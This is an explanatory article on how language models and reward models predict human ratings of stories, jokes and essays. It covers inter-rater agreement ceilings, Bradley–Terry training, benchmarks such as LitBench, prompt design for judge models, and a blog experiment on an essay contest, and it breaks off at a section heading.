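# How AI models predict human ratings of subjective work and combine their own judgement with estimates of majority opinion

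## What a rating of subjective work measures

Language models now do much of the rating that human readers used to do. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores or compares outputs, can grade stories, jokes or chatbot replies far faster than a panel of people. Developers also train reward models on human preferences and use their scores to train other models. Stories, essays, jokes and images are taste-laden outputs, meaning that their scores depend on who is scoring and, unlike the grade for a sum, can't be checked against a correct answer. A model that rates them is in effect predicting how people would respond, so its accuracy depends on which people they are and exactly what it has to predict.

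Suppose ten readers score an essay from 1 to 10. Four admire it and give it a 9, and six dislike it and give it a 3, so the average is 5.4. A model given only the essay predicts 5, which is within half a point of the average but at least two points from every reader's score.

### Three targets

The model's target might be a single person's score. The text alone doesn't show whether that person belongs with the four readers or the six, so the model also needs some information about the person.

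The model might instead be predicting the crowd rating, which is the average score or share of votes that a group gives the essay. The group has to be stated. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, build their framework on a named population of raters, such as the users in one region or a set of licensed radiologists. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, point to earlier work in which algorithms that did well against online crowdworkers' labels did worse against those of other groups.

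The remaining target is quality as distinct from popularity. An editor may think the essay is good and that the six readers missed the point, and more scores from similar readers will not settle the matter. Resnick and colleagues ask of any rating task whether an objective truth lies behind the labels. A tumour is present or absent whatever the radiologists say, whereas the humour of a joke depends on the person hearing it. Researchers who want to measure quality rather than popularity often turn to experts. A model that predicts expert ratings well is still predicting the opinion of a smaller and better-read group, though that may be the right thing to predict.

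The average also hides how readers split. If all ten readers give a duller essay 5, the divisive essay has the higher crowd rating, 5.4 to 5.0. Yet six of the ten prefer the duller essay, so majority opinion, the choice of more than half the group, favours that one. A middling mean can come from general indifference or from sharp division, and users can't tell which if a model outputs only the mean.

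### Correlation and accuracy on pairs

Most studies report success in one of two ways. One is correlation across items, which compares the model's scores for many essays with the crowd's ratings of them. It is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. A model can score everything too low and still correlate well. *SCRIBE* (2026) studied how strongly people associate words with properties such as motion or pleasantness. For words shown without context, the averaged scores of four language models were about one point below the human averages on a scale of 0 to 6, but the correlation was still 0.73.

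Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the same item as the humans. Random guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is less obvious because it depends on what the model is predicting.

If 70% of a large population prefers essay A to essay B, a model predicting the vote of one randomly drawn reader can do no better than answer A, which will be right 70% of the time. A model predicting the majority's choice can be right every time. On a set of pairs that all split this way, 70% accuracy is the best a model can expect against single votes, but it means three errors in every ten pairs against the population's majority. Small panels fall in between. The majority of three random voters is A in 78% of cases, and the majority of eleven is A in 92%, so a model that always answers A scores higher as the experimenter hires more voters, even though its answers stay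 the same.

Resnick and colleagues prove the general point with a 60% split. From this they argue, against common practice, that when labels express taste, evaluators should score the model against one rater at a time and average the results. A majority label gives a model the same full credit for siding with 51% of people as for siding with 95%, and they construct a case in which scoring against panels ranks two classifiers in the wrong order. Their argument assumes that the aim is to agree with a random member of the population. The majority is the right target for someone who instead wants to forecast which of two stories will win a vote.

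Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of text. The model that ranked best as a judge on the usual agreement scores performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for items with more than one reasonable answer.

### The ceiling

Disagreement among raters puts a limit on correlation too. Let ρ be the inter-rater correlation, that is, the correlation between the scores that two randomly chosen raters give the same items. Treat each score as the essay's long-run crowd rating (the average that an unlimited number of raters from the group would give) plus a deviation peculiar to the rater. If scores have a variance of 1, differences between essays account for ρ of it and the deviations for 1 − ρ. Averaging k raters keeps the part that comes from the essays and divides the other part by k. The share of the panel average's variance that reflects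 the essays is therefore

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This share is the reliability of the average, and the expression is the Spearman–Brown formula. The reliability is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k raters. Even perfect predictions of every essay's long-run crowd rating would correlate with the panel's average only at the square root of the reliability, so that is the ceiling on any predictor's expected correlation.

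With ρ = 0.25 and ten readers, the reliability is 2.5/3.25, or 0.77, and the ceiling is 0.88. The ceiling is 0.50 with one reader and about 0.99 with a hundred. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists a study in which 66 people judged how sarcastic synthetic speech sounded. The coefficient was 0.15 for a single rater and 0.92 for the average of all 66, as the formula predicts.

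An extreme case comes from *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit that compared judge models with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. Those averages had an estimated reliability of only 0.093, which limits a judge model's expected correlation with them to about 0.30. A model that reached 0.25 would look nearly useless despite being close to that limit. The audit notes that the limit depends on assumptions, since the reliability estimate mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks sampled within each occupation.

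The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their deviations are independent of one another and of the model's errors. A model trained on other scores from the same ten readers might learn that this panel is unusually fond of nature writing. It could then exceed the ceiling without being any better at predicting the ratings of readers in general.

### How many raters a predictor is worth

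A correlation of 0.80 is hard to interpret on its own. One remedy is to ask how large a human panel would do equally well. The average of m raters correlates with the long-run crowd rating at the square root of mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to the model's own correlation with the long-run crowd rating, r, and solving for m gives

m = r²(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − r²)).

The r in this formula is the model's correlation with the long-run rating. Most studies report its correlation with the average of a small panel, and dividing that by the ceiling gives r. If a model correlates at 0.70 with the average of the ten readers above, its correlation with the long-run rating is 0.70/0.88, or about 0.80, and the model is worth a little over five readers. Using 0.70 as r would give about three.

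Resnick and colleagues define this rater equivalence more generally, as the size of the smallest human panel whose combined judgement scores at least as well as the model on whatever measure the evaluator chooses. They read it off a curve of panel score against panel size. They warn that combining the panel's votes crudely weakens the panel and so makes the model look better by comparison.

Model scores that correlate less with human averages can still be equivalent to more human raters. In *SCRIBE*, the models' averaged scores correlated with human averages at 0.73 for words without context and at 0.69 for words in sentences that played down the property being rated. Yet the scores were equivalent to 2.6 raters for words without context and 5.1 for words in those sentences. Individual raters agreed less about the words in sentences (0.27, compared with 0.40 without context), so each rater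 provided less information about the consensus.

Claims that a model has reached human level usually compare it with one person, which is a weaker standard than the reliability ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares the ceiling with the average correlation between one rater and the mean of all the others. These two standards can differ widely. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the speech of language learners. Agreement averaged about 0.39 between two raters and roughly 0.6 between one rater and the consensus, while the ceiling was 0.99. An automatic scorer at 0.80 would beat the average rater and match the consensus about as well as the average score of three raters.

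*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of ads placed in chatbot answers, found the same pattern. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5 tracked the group average better than 29 of 36 individual participants, and its rater equivalence was about two.

### How far people agree

All of this depends on ρ, which differs greatly between kinds of judgement. In October 2026 Spangher and colleagues assembled published measurements of human agreement for hundreds of criteria that people apply to writing, humour and other work. A language-model agent searched for the studies, and a second pass checked each statistic against the original paper. The coefficients α and κ in the table measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

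| What people judged | Raters and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Funniness of short texts | 20 raters per text, 10,000 texts | α = 0.12 |
| Funniness of tweets | 27,282 tweets | α = 0.16 |
| Funniness, judged by joke writers | 7 raters, 80 texts | α = 0.40 |
| Originality of jokes, judged by comedians | 3 raters, 240 jokes | κ = 0.19 |
| Offensiveness of short texts | 20 raters per text, 10,000 texts | α = 0.52 |
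| Craft of short stories, expert pass-or-fail tests | 3 of 10 experts per story, 48 stories | κ = 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the test |
| Better of two literary excerpts, readers with graduate writing training | not listed | κ = 0.41 to 0.67 |
| Better of two literary excerpts, lay readers | not listed | κ = 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Readability of passages | 7 raters, 30 passages | median κ = 0.50 between pairs of raters |
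| Readability of scientific summaries, in two categories | not listed | κ = 0.6 |

The figures for funniness and offensiveness in short texts come from the same study, and they show how much agreement depends on what raters are asked. These coefficients are not quite inter-rater correlations, because α also falls when some raters are more generous than others, but they are close enough for a rough calculation. With 20 raters per text, the ceiling is about 0.86 for funniness and 0.98 for offensiveness. A model that correlates at 0.70 with the long-run rating predicts it about as well as the average of seven raters for funniness, but less well than a single rater for offensiveness.

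Training seems to raise agreement in literary judgement, where the trained readers agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. The evidence for humour is mixed. Joke writers agreed with one another more than the crowds did, but the writers and the crowds rated different texts. The three comedians hardly agreed on what was original.

Across the 679 criteria for which Spangher and colleagues found a study (excluding a small group on which language models had hit a limit), agreement among raters was high for 4%, moderate for 43% and low for 53%. The 53% is probably too high as a general estimate, because the study of 48 stories accounts for 131 of the 357 low verdicts, and many studies measured agreement about a whole story or manuscript when the criterion concerned one part of it. Some of the high verdicts are also suspect. For example, ten poets rating the creativity of 205 poems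 reached α = 0.83, but that is the reliability of their combined rating. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet.

Low agreement among people is also easier for a judge model to match. *HumorRank* (2026) asked three people to compare 90 pairs of outputs that had already been selected as funny. For two of the three, agreement with a judge built on Meta's Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from agreement among the people. With so few raters and pairs, the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

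A low coefficient also doesn't show why people disagree. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three causes: real differences in how people read an item, lapses of attention, and forced choices, where a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one. The cause makes little difference when predicting a crowd rating, as long as the deviations average out, but it matters a great deal when predicting one person's score, because a model can learn a reader's taste from their past scores but can't learn when they will stop paying attention.

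### What raters expect

Some influences on ratings do not average out. If every member of a panel has heard that a writer is brilliant, all their scores may shift in the same direction. Adding more raters does not remove the shift, and the reliability formula does not measure it.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much expectations affect people's ratings of language models. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks: generating an image, writing a persuasive message and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, they read a web page about the model, which was accurate for a third of them, overstated the model's ability for another third and understated it for the rest. Participants who read the overstated description initially rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those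 who read the understated one. The gap narrowed as they used the model but did not close. GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work. Those scores depended on which model participants had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on them.

The researchers then used two questionnaires to examine what predicted the change in each person's impressions. Whether the model had met expectations strongly predicted the change (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), but the quality of the work did not significantly predict it (−0.01 and 0.11). The coefficients for expectations deserve some caution because the same people reported both their expectations and their impressions in a single session. The gap between the groups is firmer evidence because the researchers assigned the descriptions themselves.

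Participants rated a tool they had just used, so the effect may be a different size when readers score a finished story. Where the effect does carry over, a model given only the text lacks part of what produced the rating. Morabito and colleagues recommend that evaluators either hide from raters which model they are rating, or measure the raters' expectations and adjust for them.

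## Training models on human ratings

A model can learn to predict human ratings from earlier ones. Developers usually start from comparisons rather than scores, because two readers who use a 10-point scale differently may still agree on which of two stories is better. They collect pairs of texts with a record of which one people preferred, train a language model to give the preferred text the higher score, and test it on new pairs. The trained model, called a reward model, can score texts no person has read.

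### From comparisons to scores

The standard method starts with an existing language model and adds a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number, s. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired comparisons, then converts two such numbers into the probability that a reader prefers text A to text B:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

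Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them, and a single score means nothing without another to compare it with.

For each comparison that A won, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−log σ(s_A − s_B).

When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is 0.69 if the model scores them equally, 0.13 if it scores A higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores B higher by 2.

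Now suppose that many readers vote on the same pair and a share p of them choose A. Writing d for the gap s_A − s_B, the average loss per vote is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which is zero only when σ(d) = p. The loss is therefore lowest at

d = log(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of the vote share. If 70% of readers choose A, the fitted gap tends to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A 51% share gives 0.04 and a 95% share gives 2.94. With enough votes, the gap shows how strongly the group leans as well as which way.

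The model has only one score per text, however, so it can't fit every pattern of votes. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up to 1.69, and the model has to predict that 84% prefer A to C. It can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### What a single winner leaves out

Many datasets record only the winner of each pair. This amounts to setting p to 1, so the slope of the loss becomes σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every d. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, however close the vote was.

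In practice the gaps between scores level off near the log-odds that one kind of text wins a majority over another, because the model has to treat similar texts alike. These odds exaggerate the odds of winning a single reader's vote. If 70% of readers prefer text A to text B, for example, A wins the majority in 92% of eleven-reader panels. A model trained on the panels' verdicts moves towards a gap of nearly 2.5, instead of the 0.85 that matches individual readers' votes. It may still rank the texts correctly, but it will make mild preferences look strong.

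Training on vote shares preserves the difference between narrow and wide majorities. The developer replaces the target of 1 in the average loss with the observed share, so a 51% pair pulls the gap between the two items' scores towards 0.04 and a 95% pair pulls it towards 2.94. Treating every vote as a separate comparison has the same effect, except that pairs with more votes count for more. The shares are noisy when panels are small. With ten voters and a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

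Ratings on a scale also show how strongly a rater prefers one text to another. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with an expert's edited version. Every paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10. A small model trained only on which version was better averaged 67.7% accuracy on five test sets. The same model averaged 73.4% when trained on the scores and 74.3% when trained on both.

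Nearly all of the gain from 67.7% to 73.4% comes from one test set of 144 pairs of longer stories, so it is weaker evidence for keeping the scores than it looks. With Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, training on scores alone gave the worst result (47.9%, against 57.6% for winners alone). Training on both scores and winners was best for each model.

### Reward models that give reasons

A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs a number and no explanation. A generative reward model reads both texts and writes its verdict, either simply as one letter, A or B, or as an assessment of the two texts followed by a choice. Written reasoning improves models' accuracy in mathematics and programming, and developers hoped it would also improve their judgements of writing.

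Imitation and reinforcement learning are two common ways to teach a model to write these reasons. In imitation, a stronger model writes explanations for the training pairs, and the reward model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the reward model writes its own explanations and receives a reward whenever its verdict matches the human one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out a weakness of rewarding verdicts. With only two verdicts available, a bad argument will often lead to the right one by luck, and training then reinforces the bad argument. Their remedy is a second model that learns from 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. For each pair it lists the points that a good critique should make, then counts how many the reward model's critique got right (m), left out (u) or got wrong (e). A wrong verdict earns nothing. A right verdict earns 1 plus a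 bonus proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 compare the critiques with human ones. The share of one model's correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique fell from 26% without the bonus to 17% with it.

### Learning from upvotes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward model on short stories. The data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The researchers paired stories and labelled the one with more upvotes the winner.

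Raw upvote counts are misleading because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the winner appeared later than the loser. They also required at least 10 upvotes per story and a difference of at least 25% between the two counts. The longer story still won 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

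Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length balancing, levelled off at 70% and usually picked the longer story. Both did worse than the same model trained on the filtered set.

The best off-the-shelf judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more upvoted story in 73% of test pairs. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's models scored 70 or 71%, and Llama 3.1 8B only 58%. After training on LitBench, a Bradley–Terry model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 78%, as did a generative reward model that gave only a verdict. When the generative model also wrote reasons, its accuracy fell to 72%.

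It is less clear what these models learned to predict. An upvote shows that someone read a story and liked it enough to click, but not that they preferred it to the other story in the pair, which they may never have opened. If one story has 140 upvotes and the other has 100, it doesn't follow that 58% of readers preferred the first, so the gap between the stories' fitted scores can't be read as the log-odds of a reader's choice. Fein and colleagues also warn that humour, posting time, social dynamics and the writer's reputation affect the count. In the first version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

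Still, upvotes reflect the writing to some extent. A simple model using only 32 features extracted from the texts picked the winner 61% of the time. Introspection, dark humour and warm family relationships counted in a story's favour, while long stretches of world-building counted against it. These preferences concern style and content, though they may be peculiar to one forum.

### Pairs matched for correctness

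A reward model might do well on a writing test just by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to rule this out with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The test included a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too far apart.

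Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, and 14 off-the-shelf judges averaged 53.9%, both close to chance. A reward model that writes out its reasoning reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

But the 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs alone. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. The average over all three models and both languages is 64.6%. This is the fair figure to compare with 52.7%, and it reduces the advantage from 29 percentage points to 12.

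The 52.7% figure is also doubtful. One of the four standard models is designed for mathematics. In every genre, its English results match to the decimal those of a model almost four times its size, which suggests a copying error. The best of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, level with the second-best reasoning model.

### Whether written reasons help

Written reasons lowered accuracy by 6 points on LitBench, but the models that wrote reasons did best on WritingPreferenceBench. The two tests differ in their labels, texts and the models they compared, and any of these differences might explain the conflict.

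The choice of models is the biggest problem for the claim that reasoning helps. Fein and colleagues trained generative models on the same pairs with and without reasons, so the drop must come from the reasons or from how the models learned to write them. Ying and colleagues compared finished models that also differed in underlying language model and training data. Their results suggest these differences matter a great deal. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is about the same size as the best model and also writes reasons, but it scored 25 points lower in English. Reasoning also did not help the off-the-shelf judges. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, scored 48% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, which does not, scored 69%.

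The labels could still matter. Annotators who follow written guidelines judge by stated criteria, and a model can work through similar criteria in writing, but someone who upvotes a joke may have no reasons for a model to reconstruct. Neither study tested this. The length matching in WritingPreferenceBench was also loose, since the lengths of the winning English texts varied three times as much as those of the losing ones. Any of the models could have exploited this, but most scored near chance.

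There is better evidence that the training method matters. The LitBench models were trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which picked the right story only 70% of the time. Li and colleagues later tried several methods on Google's Gemma 3 12B, which scored 67.0% on LitBench before any further training. Imitating human critiques of general chatbot answers lowered this to 63.8%. Rewarding correct verdicts left it at 66.7%, and rewarding good critiques as well raised it to 69.6%.

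Learning to imitate explanations doesn't always hurt a model, however. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B with explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote by following examples from two professional writers. The version trained on winners improved from 57.6% to 67.3% when it learned to write explanations, and to 70.2% when it received them only as extra input during training and gave its verdict without any. It had 1,000 pairs to learn from, far fewer than the LitBench models, so the explanations may have made up for scarce data. Most of the improvement came on two test sets that include comparisons of AI-written with human-written text.

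The data show that training a model to write reasons can raise or lower its accuracy by several points, depending on the training method. They don't establish that judging taste requires reasoning, and they don't explain the 81.8% figure.

Reruns from 2026 don't support the stronger claim either. Li and colleagues ran LitBench on RM-R1-14B, a larger model from the same family as the one that scored 81.8%. It scored 65.1%, below the 69.8% of UltraRM-13B, an older reward model that outputs only a score. Their own models scored at most 70%, although their training data included LitBench pairs. The original study's specialised models scored 78%.

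*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. With a plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o mini to 64% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. GPT-5.2 scored 53%. Qwen3-32B scored 62% without reasoning, but 263 pairs are too few to establish a difference that small. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current models may do better.

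Many of the errors came from inconsistency. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 62% of pairs when the texts swapped places, so on those pairs it was right in exactly one of the two orders. Its overall accuracy of 58% therefore implies that it was right about 72% of the time on the pairs where it gave the same answer twice. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict in 46% of pairs and was right on only about 55% of the rest. Checking both orders and discarding the pairs where the verdict changed would leave a fairly good signal on fewer pairs for some judges, but almost no signal for others.

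### Whose ratings the model has learned

Reward models can fail badly on texts and raters unlike those in their training data. An example is how Fein and colleagues' best Reddit-trained model performed on the five test sets that Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled.

| What the pairs contain | Who judged them | Model trained on Reddit upvotes | Model trained on expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written and human-written paragraphs | Experts | 50% | 99.8% |
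| Longer stories by AI models and people | Experts | 47% | 81% |
| AI-written paragraphs and expert edits of them | Experts | 48% | 73% |
| Two human-written passages | Experts | 67% | 67% |
| AI responses to writing requests | Crowd | 54% | 51% |

The Reddit model, trained on stories by people, did well only when both passages were by people. The edit-trained model, which learned from AI text and experts' corrections to it, did best when the pair included AI text. Its near-perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of literary judgement, because a commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same pairs. Neither model predicted the crowd's votes well.

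The edit-trained model seems to track expert opinion beyond its own test sets. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to mark up passages by people and language models. The writers were more likely to find expressions creative in passages that the edit-trained model scored higher (odds ratio 1.30). The check is not fully independent because Chakrabarty worked on both studies.

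Saakyan and colleagues also had GPT-5 count the phrases in each text that didn't fit their context. Crowds tended to prefer the text with fewer of these phrases, but the count didn't predict experts' choices. The two groups judged different texts, which may explain the difference.

Labels can also reflect the opinions of other models. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes StoryReward, a model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Only about 6,000 of the pairs compare human-written stories by their popularity with readers. In another 30,000, a human-written story counts as better than a version that a language model deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending. In 10,000 more, an AI continuation based on the human author's continuation counts as better than one written without it. The researchers checked each of these two assumptions on 20 examples.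 In the remaining pairs, over half of the total, a language model picked the better of two AI-written stories.

In the test of StoryReward, a model has to pick the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The better version of StoryReward was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 53.5% for Qwen3-8B, the model it is based on. The edit-trained model scored 24.0%, no better than guessing. But for the AI-written stories, the correct answers began as rankings by four language models. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly, and otherwise checked the models' majority ranking. The 75.0% therefore measures agreement with a mixture of human and AI opinion.

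### Choosing outputs by predicted rating

One practical use of a reward model is to generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the model's scores and readers' ratings among drafts of the same piece. If both are roughly normally distributed, the chosen draft will on average be better than a random one by

r × e_N standard deviations,

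where e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.77 for 16 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.34 for 64, so extra drafts soon add little. A high correlation across varied texts doesn't guarantee a high r here, because drafts of one piece resemble one another. The winning draft's score will also tend to be too flattering, since selection favours drafts that the model overrates.

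Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether selecting edits by their model's scores improved writing. They took 100 AI-written drafts, generated 20 edited versions of each and discarded any that the model scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked the original, a random edited version and the highest-scoring one. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so choosing by score improved the text more than editing alone did.

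Individual writers also preferred the higher-scoring of two versions more often when the gap between the scores was larger. They preferred it only 55% of the time when the gap was less than half a point, but 80% of the time when it was more than three points.

Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises and asked people to rank them. People ranked StoryReward's choice above each rival reward model's in 68 to 75% of cases, and below it in 14 to 26%. But the rivals were weak, having scored between 15% and 50% on the four-story test, so these results don't show how much better StoryReward's choices were than a random story.

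Selection worked much less well for the Reddit-trained model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that the Reddit-trained model scored highest and lowest. The crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. Disagreement among readers keeps this figure below 100%, but by the formula above, the best and worst of 64 stories should be about 4.7r standard deviations apart. A result this close to 50% suggests that either r was low or readers saw little difference between the stories. The model was trained on human-written stories but was ranking AI-written ones, a change that had also hurt its performance on the expert-judged tests.

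Developers can also train the writing model to produce text with higher predicted ratings, which may change that model's own preferences. Li and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model and raised its score on a creative-writing benchmark from 15.2 to 21.4, compared with 19.2 when they used a reward model trained only on correct verdicts. GPT-5.5, another AI model, graded the writing, and human readers have not yet confirmed the improvement.

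## Asking a model for its own score or for the audience's

A developer with no past ratings to train on can ask an off-the-shelf language model to rate a text. The prompt can ask for the model's own judgement ("How good is this story, from 1 to 10?") or for a prediction of the audience's rating ("How will this magazine's subscribers rate this story, from 1 to 10?").

The two answers can differ, just as an editor may admire a story told backwards and still expect most subscribers to give up on the second page. If the developer wants to know what subscribers will think, the audience prompt has the advantage of letting the model use what it knows about them, though the model may also rely on false assumptions. For example, a model that wrongly assumes readers of a science magazine dislike poetry will score poems too low for that audience. The own-judgement prompt avoids this mistake, but its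 scores still reflect the model's own taste.

### Pairs, order and anchors

With either prompt, the experimenter has to decide what to show the model. The simplest design is to present one story at a time and request a number, but then the standard is unclear. A 6 could mean that the story is good for a school exercise or poor for a published author.

Some models respond to this uncertainty by giving high scores. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 200 short stories one at a time on a 5-point scale. Its creativity scores averaged 4.90 for stories by people and exactly 5.00 for stories by AI models. Because every AI story got a 5, the scores can't be used to rank them.

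Showing a model two stories together lets it compare them. Asking it to score each story, rather than just pick a winner, also shows how far apart it rates them.

When judges compare texts in pairs, many favour a text for its position. Suppose a judge adds 0.8 points to whichever text comes first, and would otherwise give story A 6.0 and story B 6.5. A wins by 6.8 to 6.5 if it comes first, but B wins by 7.3 to 6.0 if the order is reversed. Averaging the two orders gives A 6.4 and B 6.9, which restores the half-point gap but doubles the number of queries. A method that needs fewer queries is to give each story many different opponents and put it first in half of its matches. Every story then gets the same average bonus of 0.4, so the bonus doesn't change the ranking. Both methods fully correct for position only if the bonus is the same size for every text.

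Anchors define the numbers on a scale, for example by stating that 5 is a typical entry and that scores of 8 or more should be rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested the effect of such details by having ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Prompts that described each point on the scale and gave examples cut the average bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a 7-point scale. The same changes made almost no difference for sentiment, on which the human raters agreed more. The detailed prompts also contained more examples and instructions, so the anchors may not account for all of the improvement.

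The choice of scale also mattered. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because zero reads as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Unlike a constant bias of this kind, bunching at the top of the scale affects a ranking. Anchors prevent bunching only if they set a demanding standard. The judge that Tutone and colleagues used had anchors, but they defined a 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality being rated, which many competent stories can show. Anchors that define a score relative to the other entries make many perfect scores less likely.

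The evidence that comparing items in pairs improves accuracy is weaker than the argument for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time when it compared two proposals and 58% when it scored them separately. *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found comparison less reliable than separate scores. Its judges compared short Persian literary texts with a reference text, and their verdicts depended heavily on which reference they saw. Comparing each item with many others should average out much of this effect.

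### The essay contest

In *I've Solved Content Discovery!* (June 2026), the blogger philosophybear tried both prompts on entries to the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2025 contest for reviews of anything except books. The blog's readers had rated the reviews. The sample contained 57 essays of under 8,000 words: five finalists, two honourable mentions, about 30 others from the top 50 and 20 picked at random from the rest. It left out all three prizewinning essays, because each was too long or had been withdrawn by its author.

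For the own-judgement test, the blogger used two of Anthropic's Claude models, the small and cheap Haiku and the larger Opus. Each model scored every essay in matches against ten different opponents, and each essay was shown first in five of them. This took 285 comparisons per model, compared with 3,192 for showing every pair in both orders. The blogger estimates that 50 matches per essay would have raised the correlation by only about 0.01.

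The model's instructions were to judge a writing contest and score both essays in each match from 0 to 10. A 5 meant a typical, competent submission. The model was supposed to use the full range but rarely give scores of 8 or more or 2 or less. It replied with only the two scores. An essay's final score was the average of its match scores from both models.

These scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ratings. Four of the five finalists were in the models' top five, which would happen in about one in 16,000 random orderings. The models ranked the fifth finalist, a review of taking part in Phase I clinical trials, 19th. The blogger guesses that it appealed to Astral Codex Ten's readers because many have a medical background. If so, a model that knew who was voting could have taken that into account.

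The two models' own judgements also differed in taste. Opus ranked essays with odd premises, such as the blogger's own review of a friend's soul, higher than Haiku did. A third Claude model's ratings of how odd each premise was correlated at 0.55 with the gap between the two models' rankings. Readers tended to agree more with Opus on odd premises, but more with Haiku on essays that broke with the usual form of a review. Averaging the two models' scores gave a much higher correlation with readers' ratings than either model's scores alone.

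Only Opus received the audience prompt. It named the contest, described the voters as readers of the blog, and told the model to predict how well each essay would do with them rather than judge its quality in the abstract. Opus wrote about 120 words on each essay's likely reception before scoring its predicted standing from 0 to 10. These scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the readers' ranking.

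### Whether the audience prompt was better

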